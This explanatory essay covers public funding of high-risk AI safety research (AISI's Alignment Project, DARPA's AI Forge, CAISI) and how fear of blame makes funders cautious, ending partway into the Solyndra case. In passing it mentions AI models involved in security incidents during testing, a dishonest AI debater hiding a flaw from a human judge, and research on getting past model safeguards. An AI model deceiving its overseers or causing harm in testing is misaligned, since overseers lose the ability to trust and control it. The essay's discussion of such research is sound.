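# How public funders can keep supporting high-risk AI safety research after visible failures

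## What public agencies fund in AI safety, and the ways it can fail

AI safety research is scientific and engineering work to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm by malfunctioning, being misused, or pursuing something their makers never intended. AI companies do much of this work on their own products. Governments fund some of the rest through research councils, defense research agencies and, since 2023, a few specialized AI institutes.

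Much of that public money goes to ideas that will probably not work. The officials who choose them answer to ministers, legislators, auditors and the press. A visible failure, one that people outside the agency notice and hold against it, can harm an official more than a quiet success helps. One such failure may therefore push an agency toward projects that cannot embarrass anyone. Whether a funder can resist depends first on what it funds and how that work can fail.

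### Alignment research and evaluation research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, while evaluation researchers test what the systems can do and whether they behave safely.

One example of alignment work is a grant-funded project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University. Developers train a neural network with an optimizer, a procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until it performs well. Many settings of those numbers perform well, and it is hard to predict which of them a present-day optimizer will reach. Silverstein has helped develop another method, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Stanford team will test the method at meaningful scale and see whether changing one component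 of the network speeds it up. They will then study whether they can use the method's predictability to steer training toward well-behaved solutions and away from misaligned ones. If any of these steps gives disappointing results, the project would produce a technical paper but not a safer AI system.

Evaluation produces publishable results more reliably than alignment research. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, compared the hacking abilities of "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, with those of the best closed models. It found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A wider gap, or none at all, would have been just as publishable.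 An agency that needs to show results each year may therefore favour evaluation over alignment, which is one reason to watch the balance between them when a funder becomes cautious.

High-risk research has a low chance of success and a large payoff if it succeeds. "Risk" here means the risk of failure, not of harm. If a funder backed sixty projects that each had a one-in-twenty chance of success, only three would succeed on average, but the funder might still have spent its money well. Some alignment researchers describe their work this way. Resolution, a nonprofit whose founders include former AISI staff, presents its program as a set of bets, "all of which could fail".

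### The Alignment Project

The largest public grant round devoted to alignment by name is AISI's Alignment Project. Ministers launched it on July 30, 2025 with more than £15 million. The founding partners, as the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists them, were a mixture of public bodies, charities and companies:

- the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR);
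- UK Research and Innovation, the umbrella body for Britain's research councils, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's funder of long-shot research;
- the private funders Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund;
- Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and the AI company Anthropic.

Researchers could apply for up to £1 million from the UK's £15 million AI alignment project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported for comparison that Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder in the field, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, while ARIA had already committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI program.

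UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers research on how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and on how to design systems that do not attempt them. The subjects range from pure theory to experiment, and the agency invited people who had never worked on AI. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) set a quick timetable, with applications closing on September 10 and decisions due in November. AISI planned to sort the applications within a week, then give shortlisted teams four weeks to improve their proposals with the help of an AISI researcher.

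AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Feasibility and innovation conflict in high-risk research, so much depends on how reviewers weigh them. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the time, posted that about 100 of the proposals were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short of what it needed.

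New partners filled most of the gap. In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in India, the UK government announced £5.6 million from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft and others, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy also joined. This brought the total to £27 million and the number of projects in the first round of awards to 60, an average of about £450,000 each. About one in thirteen applicants received funding, and those rejected included about forty shortlisted teams.

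Public agencies fund a wide range of AI safety research. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI, including the question of what a system should remember and forget. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Ben Van Roy's project on a general mathematical model of how training could produce a system that poses catastrophic risk.

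When AISI announced the awards, it said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. On the website for *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI now puts the number of funded projects at "over 60", lists applications as closed and describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grant programs. Irving and other members of the team that ran the project have meanwhile left to found Resolution, citing the need for a large, independent organization focused on theory. AISI's notice gives no reason for the change, so linking it to their departure is a guess. Agencies rarely announce that they have become more cautious, so a program that lapses without explanation is poor evidence that an agency has done so.

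### Other public funders in late 2026

AISI has two smaller grant schemes. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, open since March 2025, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI security, including new evaluations. The institute pays monthly in arrears, against milestones. A separate scheme supports 20 projects on how AI might disrupt hospitals, banks or power grids. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October. The Treasury linked the money to testing, research and technical standards, and did not mention alignment grants. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists both Safeguarded AI and a newer program, Scaling Trust, as open for funding.

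Canada funds AI safety research on a smaller scale. CIFAR runs the research program of the Canadian AI Safety Institute and announced two commitments of about $1 million each in early 2026.

The United States spends far more on AI research in general but says much less about how much of it concerns safety. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of basic science outside medicine, puts its AI investments at over $700 million a year on its page *Super Intelligence*, named for the term that an executive order of September 2026 told agencies to adopt. The sum covers fundamental research, the use of AI in other sciences and studies of AI's economic effects, so it is not a safety budget.

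In July 2025, the White House made a more specific commitment in America's AI Action Plan, which called for a program on AI interpretability, control and robustness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's funder of long-shot research, was to lead it, with help from NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Interpretability research aims to make the behavior and decisions of AI systems understandable to people. NSF describes control research as the search for verifiable evidence that a system stays within bounds, and robustness research as work on systems that keep performing when an adversary attacks them.

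The result is a program called AI Forge. DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and Pentagon officials, and DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026) set out the resulting research challenges in June. DARPA then asked American universities what they could contribute, allowing one response per university. It planned to use the answers to shape a call for abstracts, which would end in a first "Pitch Day", according to DARPA's *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. Nearly a year after the Action Plan, the government had a list of problems and a procedure but was still designing the program that would pay for the work. The program's website later added a fourth subject, AI assurance, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. The program has both military and civil aims. Under the subject of control, for example, DARPA wants to know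 how commanders can keep authority over AI agents when a mission's objectives change.

DARPA's CLARA program is meant to produce AI that combines learned prediction with explicit rules, for uses such as medical decisions and supply chains. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reported an April 17, 2026 deadline for proposals, two phases of work, and payments tied to milestones.

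CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests AI models itself. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It has no permanent director. One was hired and fired within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its test results, and members of Congress asked why in August. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear findings will be softened to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

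Private money now exceeds much of this public funding. Resolution alone has a $160 million grant from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. That is more than four times the whole first round of the Alignment Project. Public agencies are no longer the only possible funders of risky alignment research, though a private foundation's priorities are no more permanent than a ministry's.

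### Five kinds of failure

A **technical failure** is an honestly run project that does not reach its scientific goal. One example involves "debate", a proposed method for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the theory that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. Beth Barnes tested this at OpenAI with people instead of machines, who argued over physics problems the judge had not seen. She fixed several weaknesses in the rules but found one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could build a long, plausible argument containing an error that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that something was wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would have been found by now. Irving, who had hired Barnes, told 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on AI risk, "We don't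 have a good solution to this problem." The experiment was worth doing because it warned others against relying on the simple version of debate, but a list of results would still show it as a method that did not work.

Other projects are **overtaken by events**, meaning the work goes well but the field changes before it is finished. AISI's comparison of open and closed models shows how fast this happens. A study designed in 2025 on the assumption that open models trailed by six to ten months would have relied on an outdated figure by the following year. Alignment Project applicants wrote their proposals in the summer of 2025 and learned the results in February 2026, after AI companies had released newer models.

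**Harm caused by the research itself** is the most alarming possibility. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* noted that governments were under pressure in the autumn of 2026 because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. Research on how attackers get past a model's safeguards, which the Challenge Fund invites, can also teach attackers how to do so.

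An **integrity failure** is misconduct, favoritism, a conflict of interest or misuse of money, in a funded project or in the funder. The Alignment Project shows how an accusation can arise from little evidence. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the fund, and AISI tests the most powerful AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection and only lets AISI fund more projects that had already passed review. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board and founded LawZero, one of the grantees. AISI says expert reviewers and a moderation board choose the projects, and nothing in its account suggests that Bengio took part. An adviser steering money to their own organization would be an integrity failure, and there is no evidence that anyone did so. But a hostile reporter could make the accusation from the public facts alone, and the agency would need good records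 of who decided what.

Finally, an idea can **look absurd or offensive to outsiders** even when the science is sound. AISI ran large-scale experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, to learn how dangerous such systems might be, and *Science* published the results. A critic could call the study a government program to find out how chatbots change citizens' minds, which would be technically true. This kind of criticism can start before a project has any results, even on the day its title appears in a list of grants.

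### Why safety research is hard to defend

Any funder of uncertain science faces most of these failures, but safety research has further difficulties. The first is that its successes often consist of something not happening. If an alignment method prevents a disaster, nobody can show that the disaster would have occurred without it. British ministers have dealt with this by promising a visible benefit instead. When the government launched the Alignment Project, it argued that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust. That may be right, but people adopt AI for many other reasons, so a rise in its use would be weak evidence for any particular grant.

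Alignment researchers also have no agreed measure of progress comparable to car crash tests. In those tests, as ABC News pointed out, government researchers run vehicles into walls with dummies inside, measure what happens to the dummies and publish the data. Irving recalls arguing about this in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, then a colleague at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic. Amodei expected that a model trained on enough good behavior would keep behaving well as it grew more capable. Irving expects a sharp change once systems pass human ability, because all the examples they learned from come from below that level. His favorite illustration is Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot from around 2022 that learned to answer factual questions without racist remarks. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it would readily write racist poems.

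Sparrow was a weak model by today's standards, and Irving accepts that better models may generalize better. The disagreement still matters to a funder. If Amodei is right, the improving conduct of current models is a fair measure of progress, and a project that contributes nothing to it has probably failed. On Irving's view, that improvement is weak evidence about the systems that matter most, and a proof about an idealized model might be worth more. Even the proof would be provisional, since Resolution concedes that its theories will be simplified and will always need experimental testing. An official asked to justify a failed project therefore has no agreed measure of progress to cite.

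The remaining difficulty is that the systems under study can do damage. A failed search for a new particle only wastes money, but a test of an AI agent's hacking ability can get out of control. In Britain, at least, the incidents of 2026 did not deter ministers from funding the subject, and the extra £120 million for AISI came within months of them. However, the models in those incidents belonged to private companies, so they do not show whether the Treasury would have been as generous if a government grantee had caused the damage.

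## How fear of blame changes a funding decision

Ministers were deciding about a whole institute when the Treasury found another £120 million for AISI, but most of the choices that make a research program bold or cautious are smaller. An official may have two proposals and enough money for only one. The ambitious one will probably fail, and the other will almost certainly produce a modest result. Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied how fear of blame affects such choices, mostly in welfare policy and public administration, and economists have modeled it. Their work helps explain why an honest, competent official might turn down the better project.

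### Why blame outweighs credit

Blame avoidance is what officials do to escape blame for events that others might hold against them. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians try harder to avoid blame for unpopular actions than to claim credit for popular ones. This is because voters have a negativity bias, meaning that they react more strongly to real or possible losses than to gains. A politician therefore loses more from a failure than they gain from an equal success, so it makes sense for them to keep awkward questions off the agenda, find a scapegoat, pass the decision to someone else, or join whichever side is winning.

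Weaver argued that politicians will give up discretion even where using it could have earned them credit. An official who is free to choose research projects can take credit for a breakthrough but can also be blamed for any failure. A fixed rule or a committee removes both the credit and the blame, so an official who fears blame more than they value credit will prefer it.

Although Weaver was writing about people who run for office, grant officials answer to such people, and a hearing or a hostile audit can end an official's career just as an election can end a legislator's. An official who loses the job can no longer use it to pursue other aims, so even public-spirited officials may put keeping it first.

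In a later essay, *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), Weaver distinguished two tendencies. People feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they pay more attention to bad news than to good. A failed grant is therefore more likely than a successful one to reach the newspapers, and it counts for more when it does.

### Three ways to avoid blame

In *The Blame Game*, the Oxford political scientist Christopher Hood sorts techniques for avoiding blame by whether they change how officials present events, how organizations are structured or how everyday routines are designed. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) briefly defines these techniques, and each has an obvious counterpart in research funding.

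Officials who use an **agency strategy** delegate or otherwise limit their formal responsibility. A ministry can hand the choice of grants to an arm's-length body, which the government funds but ministers do not run day to day. An official at a funder can leave the ranking of proposals to outside experts, who may themselves be biased against unusual ideas.

Officials using a **policy strategy** adopt procedures that remove their discretion or attract the least criticism. They might require preliminary results, or fund proposals strictly in order of average review score. If a project then fails, they can show that they followed the rule. But requiring preliminary results would exclude ideas too new to have any.

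With a **presentational strategy**, officials try to change what people think of the event. They may deny that anything went wrong, make excuses, or describe a dead end as a useful negative result, which it sometimes is. The British government's promise that alignment research would speed up the adoption of AI is another example, made before any project could disappoint.

All of these have legitimate uses. AISI's expert reviewers and moderation board spread responsibility for the Alignment Project's grants, but they probably also improved the choices. An outsider cannot tell why a funder created a committee just by seeing that it has one.

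Hood and colleagues found little support for the idea that spin reduces blame, or that delegation protects ministers when a service breaks down. They studied two failures of school-leaving examinations in Britain. In Scotland in 2000, missing or incomplete data affected about 16,700 of 147,000 candidates. In England in 2002, the heads of the examination boards allegedly had grade boundaries moved further than official recommendations allowed, and 1,945 candidates received better grades after a regrading. The researchers classified what officeholders said over about a hundred days of newspaper coverage and estimated how each kind of response affected the next day's level of blame. In both cases ministers took two to three weeks to admit both that there was a problem and that they were responsible for it. Separate public bodies ran and regulated the examinations, and their leaders left their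 posts, but England's education secretary resigned as well.

In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues (2016) tested whether delegating a service reduces blame on politicians. They ran an online survey experiment with 1,000 people about badly maintained streets in English towns. Some participants read that politicians managed the work, others that a unit inside the local authority did, others that a private firm did under contract, and the rest read nothing about who managed it. People blamed politicians less when an internal unit was in charge than when the politicians were, but hiring a private firm did not reduce blame. Street repair is very different from alignment research, but the result is a reason to doubt that a ministry can escape blame merely by paying someone else to choose its grants.

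*Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that executives who accepted blame after a crisis kept more public support than those who shifted it to others. Accepting blame made them look like better leaders, though avoiding the crisis would have been better still. If the finding extends to agency heads, a funder that stands by a failed project may lose less public support than one that disowns the grantee.

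### Before the event and after it

Most of these techniques work only if an official sets them up early. Delegating a decision after it has gone wrong, for example, is unlikely to convince anyone. Political scientists therefore distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, the steps officials take before a damaging event becomes public, from reactive blame avoidance, the steps they take once people start assigning blame.

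In a simple two-stage model, the chance that a failed project hurts the official who approved it is the product of two probabilities. The first is the probability that the failure becomes a blameworthy event rather than passing unnoticed. The second is the probability that the blame then has consequences for the official, such as the loss of a post, a promotion or a reputation. If outsiders notice half of all failed projects, and 80% of the noticed failures damage the official, then 40% of all failures do.

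To blame a funder, the public must see a loss and who caused it. People notice a loss more readily when it is sudden, concentrated and offensive to widely shared values, and they can assign blame more easily when few people took part in the decision. The bankruptcy of Solyndra, a solar panel maker with a large federal loan guarantee, had a company name, a sum of money and a date. A proof that turns out not to cover real neural networks has none of these, and usually gets only a paragraph in a journal article. Misuse of a grant, by contrast, is easy to understand and trace to whoever signed the grant.

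Officials' reasons for protecting themselves from blame also change once something goes wrong. Beforehand, an official who hides a decision or delegates it cannot later claim the credit if things go well, so a sensible official does this only for the most dangerous subjects. Afterward, an official under attack has no reason to hold back and will use every defense available. Subjects that are politically charged and prone to crisis are therefore likely to accumulate the most committees, automatic rules and shared responsibilities. AI safety has fit that description better since the security incidents of 2026.

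Officials' efforts to avoid blame before a failure harm research more than the fights over blame afterward, and they are much harder to study. Newspapers cover the fights, but when an official quietly turns down a proposal that could prove embarrassing, there is nothing to report. The better this precaution works, the less evidence it leaves. Researchers have to look for it indirectly, for example by comparing how agencies organize themselves in fields with more and less exposure to blame.

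### Keeping critics quiet

Some of those who might notice a failure have a motive to publicize it, and an official can keep them quiet by treating them generously. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007), the Oxford economist Clare Leaver models this with a regulator who must decide whether to be tough on an electricity company, by moving to cut its rates, or generous, by leaving them alone. The right decision depends on the company's costs, which the company knows but the regulator can only estimate. Some regulators estimate them more accurately than others. Every regulator in the model wants to decide well, but also wants a good reputation with future employers and professional peers.

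The company makes it known that it will protest in public, or "squawk", if a regulator is tough by mistake, and will say nothing about a generous decision. Able regulators still follow their own estimates, because scrutiny of their tough decisions shows their skill. Less able regulators have a reason to be generous, because nobody reveals when a generous decision was wrong. If they were always generous, however, only able regulators would ever be tough, and a single tough decision would be proof of talent that the less able would want to copy. In equilibrium, less able regulators sometimes follow their estimates and other times are generous regardless. The more they care about reputation, the more often they are too generous.

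Leaver (*American Economic Review*, 2009) tested this on American state utility commissions, whose members serve terms of different lengths. Reputation should matter less to commissioners with longer terms, because they have more years to enjoy having decided well before they return to the job market. The rival theory, that companies corrupt their regulators, predicts the opposite, because a longer term leaves more time for corruption. Allowing for differences between companies, Leaver estimated that lengthening the term from five years to six raised the chance that a company would face a rate review by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points where operating costs were lowest, and there was no effect where they were highest. An extra year was also associated with electricity bills roughly $20 lower per household per year. The data rejected the corruption theory.

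An official who funds a high-risk proposal risks more blame than one who rejects it, because the results of funded work eventually come out, while nobody learns what a rejected proposal would have discovered. Anyone can point to a grant that produced nothing, but rejected applicants who complain cannot prove that the official was wrong.

Fear of blame is in one respect a bigger problem in high-risk research than in electricity regulation. The able regulators Leaver describes welcome scrutiny because their decisions usually turn out right, but most high-risk projects fail whoever picks them. Suppose one official finds projects with a 15% chance of success and another finds projects with a 10% chance. After five projects each, the better official has a 44% chance of having no successes, against 59% for the weaker one. A reviewer would struggle to tell them apart, so even talented officials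 have a reason to avoid scrutiny. Leaver's remedy is longer terms, but DARPA has long appointed its program managers for only a few years.

### A decision rule, with numbers

These ideas fit into one inequality. Suppose an official judges a project only by what it will do to the official's own standing. Success brings credit. Failure brings blame if people notice it and pin it on the official, and blame weighs more than the same amount of credit. The official backs the project if

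**chance of success × credit > chance of failure × share of failures pinned on the official × blame × extra weight on losses.**

Each project's score is the left side minus the right side. The numbers below are invented to show how the rule behaves. Each project costs 1, blame is 1, and losses weigh twice as much as gains.

| | Risky project | Safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to the public if it succeeds | 20 | 1.2 |
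| Chance of success | 10% | 95% |
| Credit to the official if it succeeds | 5 | 0.2 |
| Average net gain to the public | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| Official's score if 40% of failures are pinned on the official | −0.22 | +0.15 |
| Official's score if 20% are | +0.14 | +0.17 |

The risky project's first score comes from an expected credit of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and an expected blame of 0.9 × 0.4 × 1 × 2 = 0.72. The official would reject the project and consider that prudent, even though the public would gain about seven times as much from it, on average, as from the safe one.

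Halving the share of failures blamed on the official makes the risky project's score positive, so the official would now accept it if it were the only proposal. It still ranks below the safe project. With these numbers, the risky project becomes acceptable once the share falls below 28%, but it overtakes the safe one only below 18%. Ranking matters when money is short, and the Alignment Project could fund only about one application in thirteen. After a reform, officials can therefore truthfully say they are willing to take risks while the grants they award hardly change.

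Under the same rule, with the payoff held at 20, the public does better with the risky project than with the safe one whenever the risky project's chance of success is above 5.7%. Officials who are blamed for 40% of failures prefer it only when that chance is above 16.4%. Projects between those two figures are worth funding, but these officials turn them down. Much of what people mean by high-risk research lies in that range.

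The least certain number is the extra weight on losses. In survey experiments about the US Congress, respondents punished politicians for bad news more quickly than they rewarded them for good news. But research on welfare reform found that voters punished governments for cuts about as much as they rewarded them for expansions, so a bias in how people process news may not carry over into how they vote. In the example, counting losses the same as gains has exactly the same effect as halving the share of pinned failures. The safe project would still come first, with a score of 0.17 against 0.14 for the risky one. Negativity bias makes the problem worse, but a project that fails nine times in ten gives even fair-minded critics many occasions for blame.

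Delegation is less effective than it seems, for a similar reason. Suppose the official hands the decision to a panel, which halves both the blame and the credit. The risky project's score goes from −0.22 to −0.11 and the safe one's from 0.15 to about 0.08. The official feels less exposed, but the ranking is the same. Protection changes the choice only if it removes a larger share of the blame than of the credit. Raising the credit can also change the choice, but in the example it would have to go from 5 to 8.7 before the official preferred the risky project.

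### Sixty projects at once

Suppose a funder backs sixty risky projects like the one above, the number in the Alignment Project's first round, and each has an independent 10% chance of success. On average six succeed, and the chance that all sixty fail is 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. Three successes would repay the whole cost, and the funder has about a 95% chance of getting at least three. The sixty together are therefore a very good bet for the public, even though hardly any one of them is a good bet for an official.

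The same portfolio contains 54 failures on average. If critics judge each project separately and blame the official for 40% of the failures, the official is blamed about 22 times, and the credit from six successes does not make up for that. Whether the official should fear this program depends almost entirely on whether critics judge the portfolio as a whole or project by project.

Funding more projects makes it more likely that some will succeed, but also that at least one will have an integrity scandal. Technical failures matter little as long as some projects succeed, but one scandal is enough to damage a funder. If each project has a 2% chance of a scandal, the chance of at least one among sixty projects is 70%. Better auditing that halved the risk for each project would only reduce this to 45%. To get it below 10%, the funder would need a rate of about one scandal in 570 projects, which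 few funders can expect.

Making fewer, larger grants, twenty in total, would lower the chance of a scandal to 33% but raise the chance that every grant fails from 0.2% to 12%. A funder with a large program of high-risk grants should expect a scandal at some point and prepare for it, because if it promises there will be none, it will probably break that promise.

The low chance that all sixty projects fail depends on their outcomes being independent. Suppose instead that they all rest on one assumption, which has an even chance of being true. If it is true, each project succeeds 20% of the time, and if it is false, none do. Each project still has a 10% chance of success and the average number of successes is still six, but the chance that all sixty fail is now 50%. If only half of the projects depended on the assumption and the others were independent, that chance would be about 2%.

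Such an assumption is easy to find in AI safety. If Irving is right about the sharp change once systems pass human ability, sixty experiments on current models could all be poor evidence about later ones. Reviewers who scored the proposals one at a time would not have made a mistake on any of them. A common cause affects scandals differently. One corrupt official who handles every grant makes a scandal less likely than sixty separate risks would, but any scandal that does occur taints the whole program.

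### Giving up too early

An agency can also become too cautious when nobody is afraid. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. They looked for the cause of such caution in how organizations learn, whereas people usually attribute it to a dislike of risk or change.

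Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes the mechanism by which unjustified low opinions outlast unjustified high ones. Someone who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake from further results, while someone who underrates it stops choosing it and never finds out. This bias is strongest against options with variable results, because they are the most likely to start with a run of bad luck.

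A funder might try the risky program from the example and quit if the first five projects fail. Each project has a 90% chance of failing, so there is a 59% chance that all five fail and the funder abandons a program that would have returned twice its cost. It would also believe that it had learned from experience. To keep the risk of wrongly abandoning the program below 10%, the funder would have to wait for 22 failures in a row before quitting.

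Five failures are weak evidence that a program is bad. Suppose the funder initially thought its projects were equally likely to have a 10% chance of success, which would make the program excellent, or a 2% chance, which would make it a waste. After five failures, it should put the probability that the program is excellent at about 40%. At those odds, the next project is still barely worth funding, and its result will help the funder judge the rest.

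Denrell extended the argument to learners who choose an option less often without dropping it. This is closer to what agencies do, since a cautious funder seldom closes a program. It cuts the next round, say from sixty projects to twenty. With twenty projects, the chance of another round with no successes is 12%, and that result would appear to justify the cut.

Fear of blame and the hot stove effect reinforce each other, since an official who expects criticism has less patience for a bad start. They need different remedies, though, because shielding an official from blame does not correct a false belief about a program's chances. To correct that belief, the funder must decide in advance how many failures it will tolerate and keep some money in lines of work that look bad so far.

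### What experiments and surveys found

The decision rule's assumptions about the people who judge officials have better evidence than its assumptions about the officials themselves.

Poul Nielsen and Donald Moynihan ran experiments with Danish politicians using data on school performance. Donaldson (2018) reported in *Politicians happy to blame public servants* that seeing the data made the politicians more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only if the results were poor. Left-wing politicians blamed education officials less after hearing that the teachers' unions distrusted the data, while conservatives did not change their minds. Nielsen and Moynihan concluded that managers who understand how politicians assign responsibility have more reason to avoid bad scores than to aim for excellent ones.

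This supports the blame side of the rule and suggests that a credit of 5 for a successful long shot is generous. It also bears on the popular remedy of publishing the success rate of grants, which funders hope will lead people to judge the whole program fairly. If politicians use such figures mainly to find someone to blame, publishing them could make officials more cautious.

*Performance and Management in the Public Sector* (Nicholson-Crotty, Nicholson-Crotty and Fernandez, 2017) found that US federal managers encouraged innovation and gave staff discretion more often when their organization was falling well short of its goals or far exceeding them. They were most cautious when it was just meeting them. This complicates the common belief that officials are timid by nature. The study used two rounds of a survey of federal employees, comparing managers' 2011 ratings of their own organization's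 performance with what employees in the same units reported in 2013 about support for new ideas and freedom to make decisions. The annual survey covers about 28,000 workplaces, according to Government Executive's *The Federal Managers Who Aren't Afraid to Take Risks*.

An agency that is barely succeeding has the most to lose from an experiment, because one that is far ahead can absorb a failure and one that is failing will be in trouble anyway. A scandal may therefore not make a research funder timid right away. If it leaves officials feeling that things can hardly get worse, they might take more risks at first and become cautious later, when the agency has recovered and they want to protect that recovery. The survey is indirect evidence for this, because it measured how employees saw their managers, and encouraging staff to try new ideas is a milder risk than spending public money on research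 that will probably fail.

Two members of the same team and another colleague later directly compared 150 public and 150 private managers in the United States. They used a well-known problem in which a disease threatens 600 people. One program saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 24% of public managers and 28% of private managers chose the gamble, which is no real difference. When the same outcomes were described as deaths, 77% of public managers and 64% of private managers chose it, a gap that is only weakly significant. In separate questions about contractors and software, the private managers were more attached to the existing arrangement.

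Earlier experiments had found public employees more cautious than private ones, but mostly in choices about their own money. These managers were deciding about other people's welfare, which is closer to what a funder does. The sample was small, and nobody could blame them for a choice about an imaginary disease. But if public managers are about as bold as private ones when blame is absent, hiring bolder people will not make a cautious agency bolder, and the cause of its caution is more likely to be what happens to its staff after a failure.

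The result that fits the theory least well comes from *Approach with care* (Timeus 2017), a dissertation at the Hertie School in Berlin. Timeus gave public professionals written scenarios about an innovation and varied whether they could expect blame or credit for the outcome. How beneficial they thought the innovation was predicted their support for it much better than the prospect of blame or credit did. The study may understate the effect of blame, because a hypothetical threat is weaker than a real one and respondents may want to appear to care about results. But the finding fits Leaver's model, in which regulators take satisfaction in deciding well, and it shows that the decision rule left out any concern the official might have for the public.

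An official who cares about the public would add to each project's score some fraction of the public's average gain. If the official is blamed for 40% of failures, the risky project scores higher than the safe one only when that fraction is above 43%. If the official is blamed for 20%, any fraction above 3.5% is enough. So a modest reduction in blame, which looked inadequate for a purely selfish official, could be enough for one who cares even slightly about the purpose of the job. Timeus's survey doesn't show that blame is unimportant, but officials who believe in their work may need less protection from it.

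They have to believe in the particular project, though, and people find long shots the hardest to believe in. Officials can also act defensively without turning an innovation down. In interviews with managers in Barcelona's city government, Timeus found that they kept outsiders out of the design of new services to keep control, then brought in private firms to implement them, largely to pass on the operational and financial risk. Outside ideas would have helped most at the design stage. A funder that behaved this way would write its research agenda alone and leave grantees to bear the consequences of failure.

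Agencies also seldom discuss risk. Timeus interviewed managers in Copenhagen's city government too, and found that what they saw as risky depended on their rank and on how closely they worked with the public. Hardly anyone discussed risk with people at other levels. *Risking innovation* (Osborne, Brandsen and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern in four countries, where public organizations treated risk as a matter of professional judgment or of insurance and safety, and seldom as a normal part of trying something new. An official in such an organization who has sixty long shots to approve cannot know whether senior managers would regard 54 failures as the expected result or as a disaster.

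## What funders did after scandals and failures

Officials often find out how their superiors regard failure only when a project fails in public. Several funders of risky work have had such failures, and their histories are a rough test of the theory. For each funder, the questions are what failed, who was blamed, what the funder changed, and what else could explain the change. Popular accounts usually skip the last question, but the best-known case, the bankruptcy of the solar panel maker Solyndra, shows why it matters.

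### Solyndra

The US Department of Energy has a loan office for energy projects that private lenders consider too risky. Much of its business is guaranteeing loans, which means promising to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. Congress created these guarantees for innovative technology in Section 1703 of the 2005 energy law. The 2009 economic stimulus law added Section 1705, a temporary program for renewable energy, power lines and biofuels. The office also lends directly to makers of fuel-efficient vehicles. These programs resemble grants for high-risk research, although they don't fund research themselves, because the department expected some borrowers to fail and set money aside for the losses.

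Solyndra, a California company, made solar panels without silicon, which was then expensive. In September 2009 it received a $535 million loan guarantee, the first under Section 1705. The price of silicon then plunged and the panels lost their advantage, according to Quartz. The company announced its bankruptcy on August 31, 2011, and the FBI raided it a week later, according to ENR's *Solyndra Bankruptcy Puts DOE on Hot Seat* (2011).

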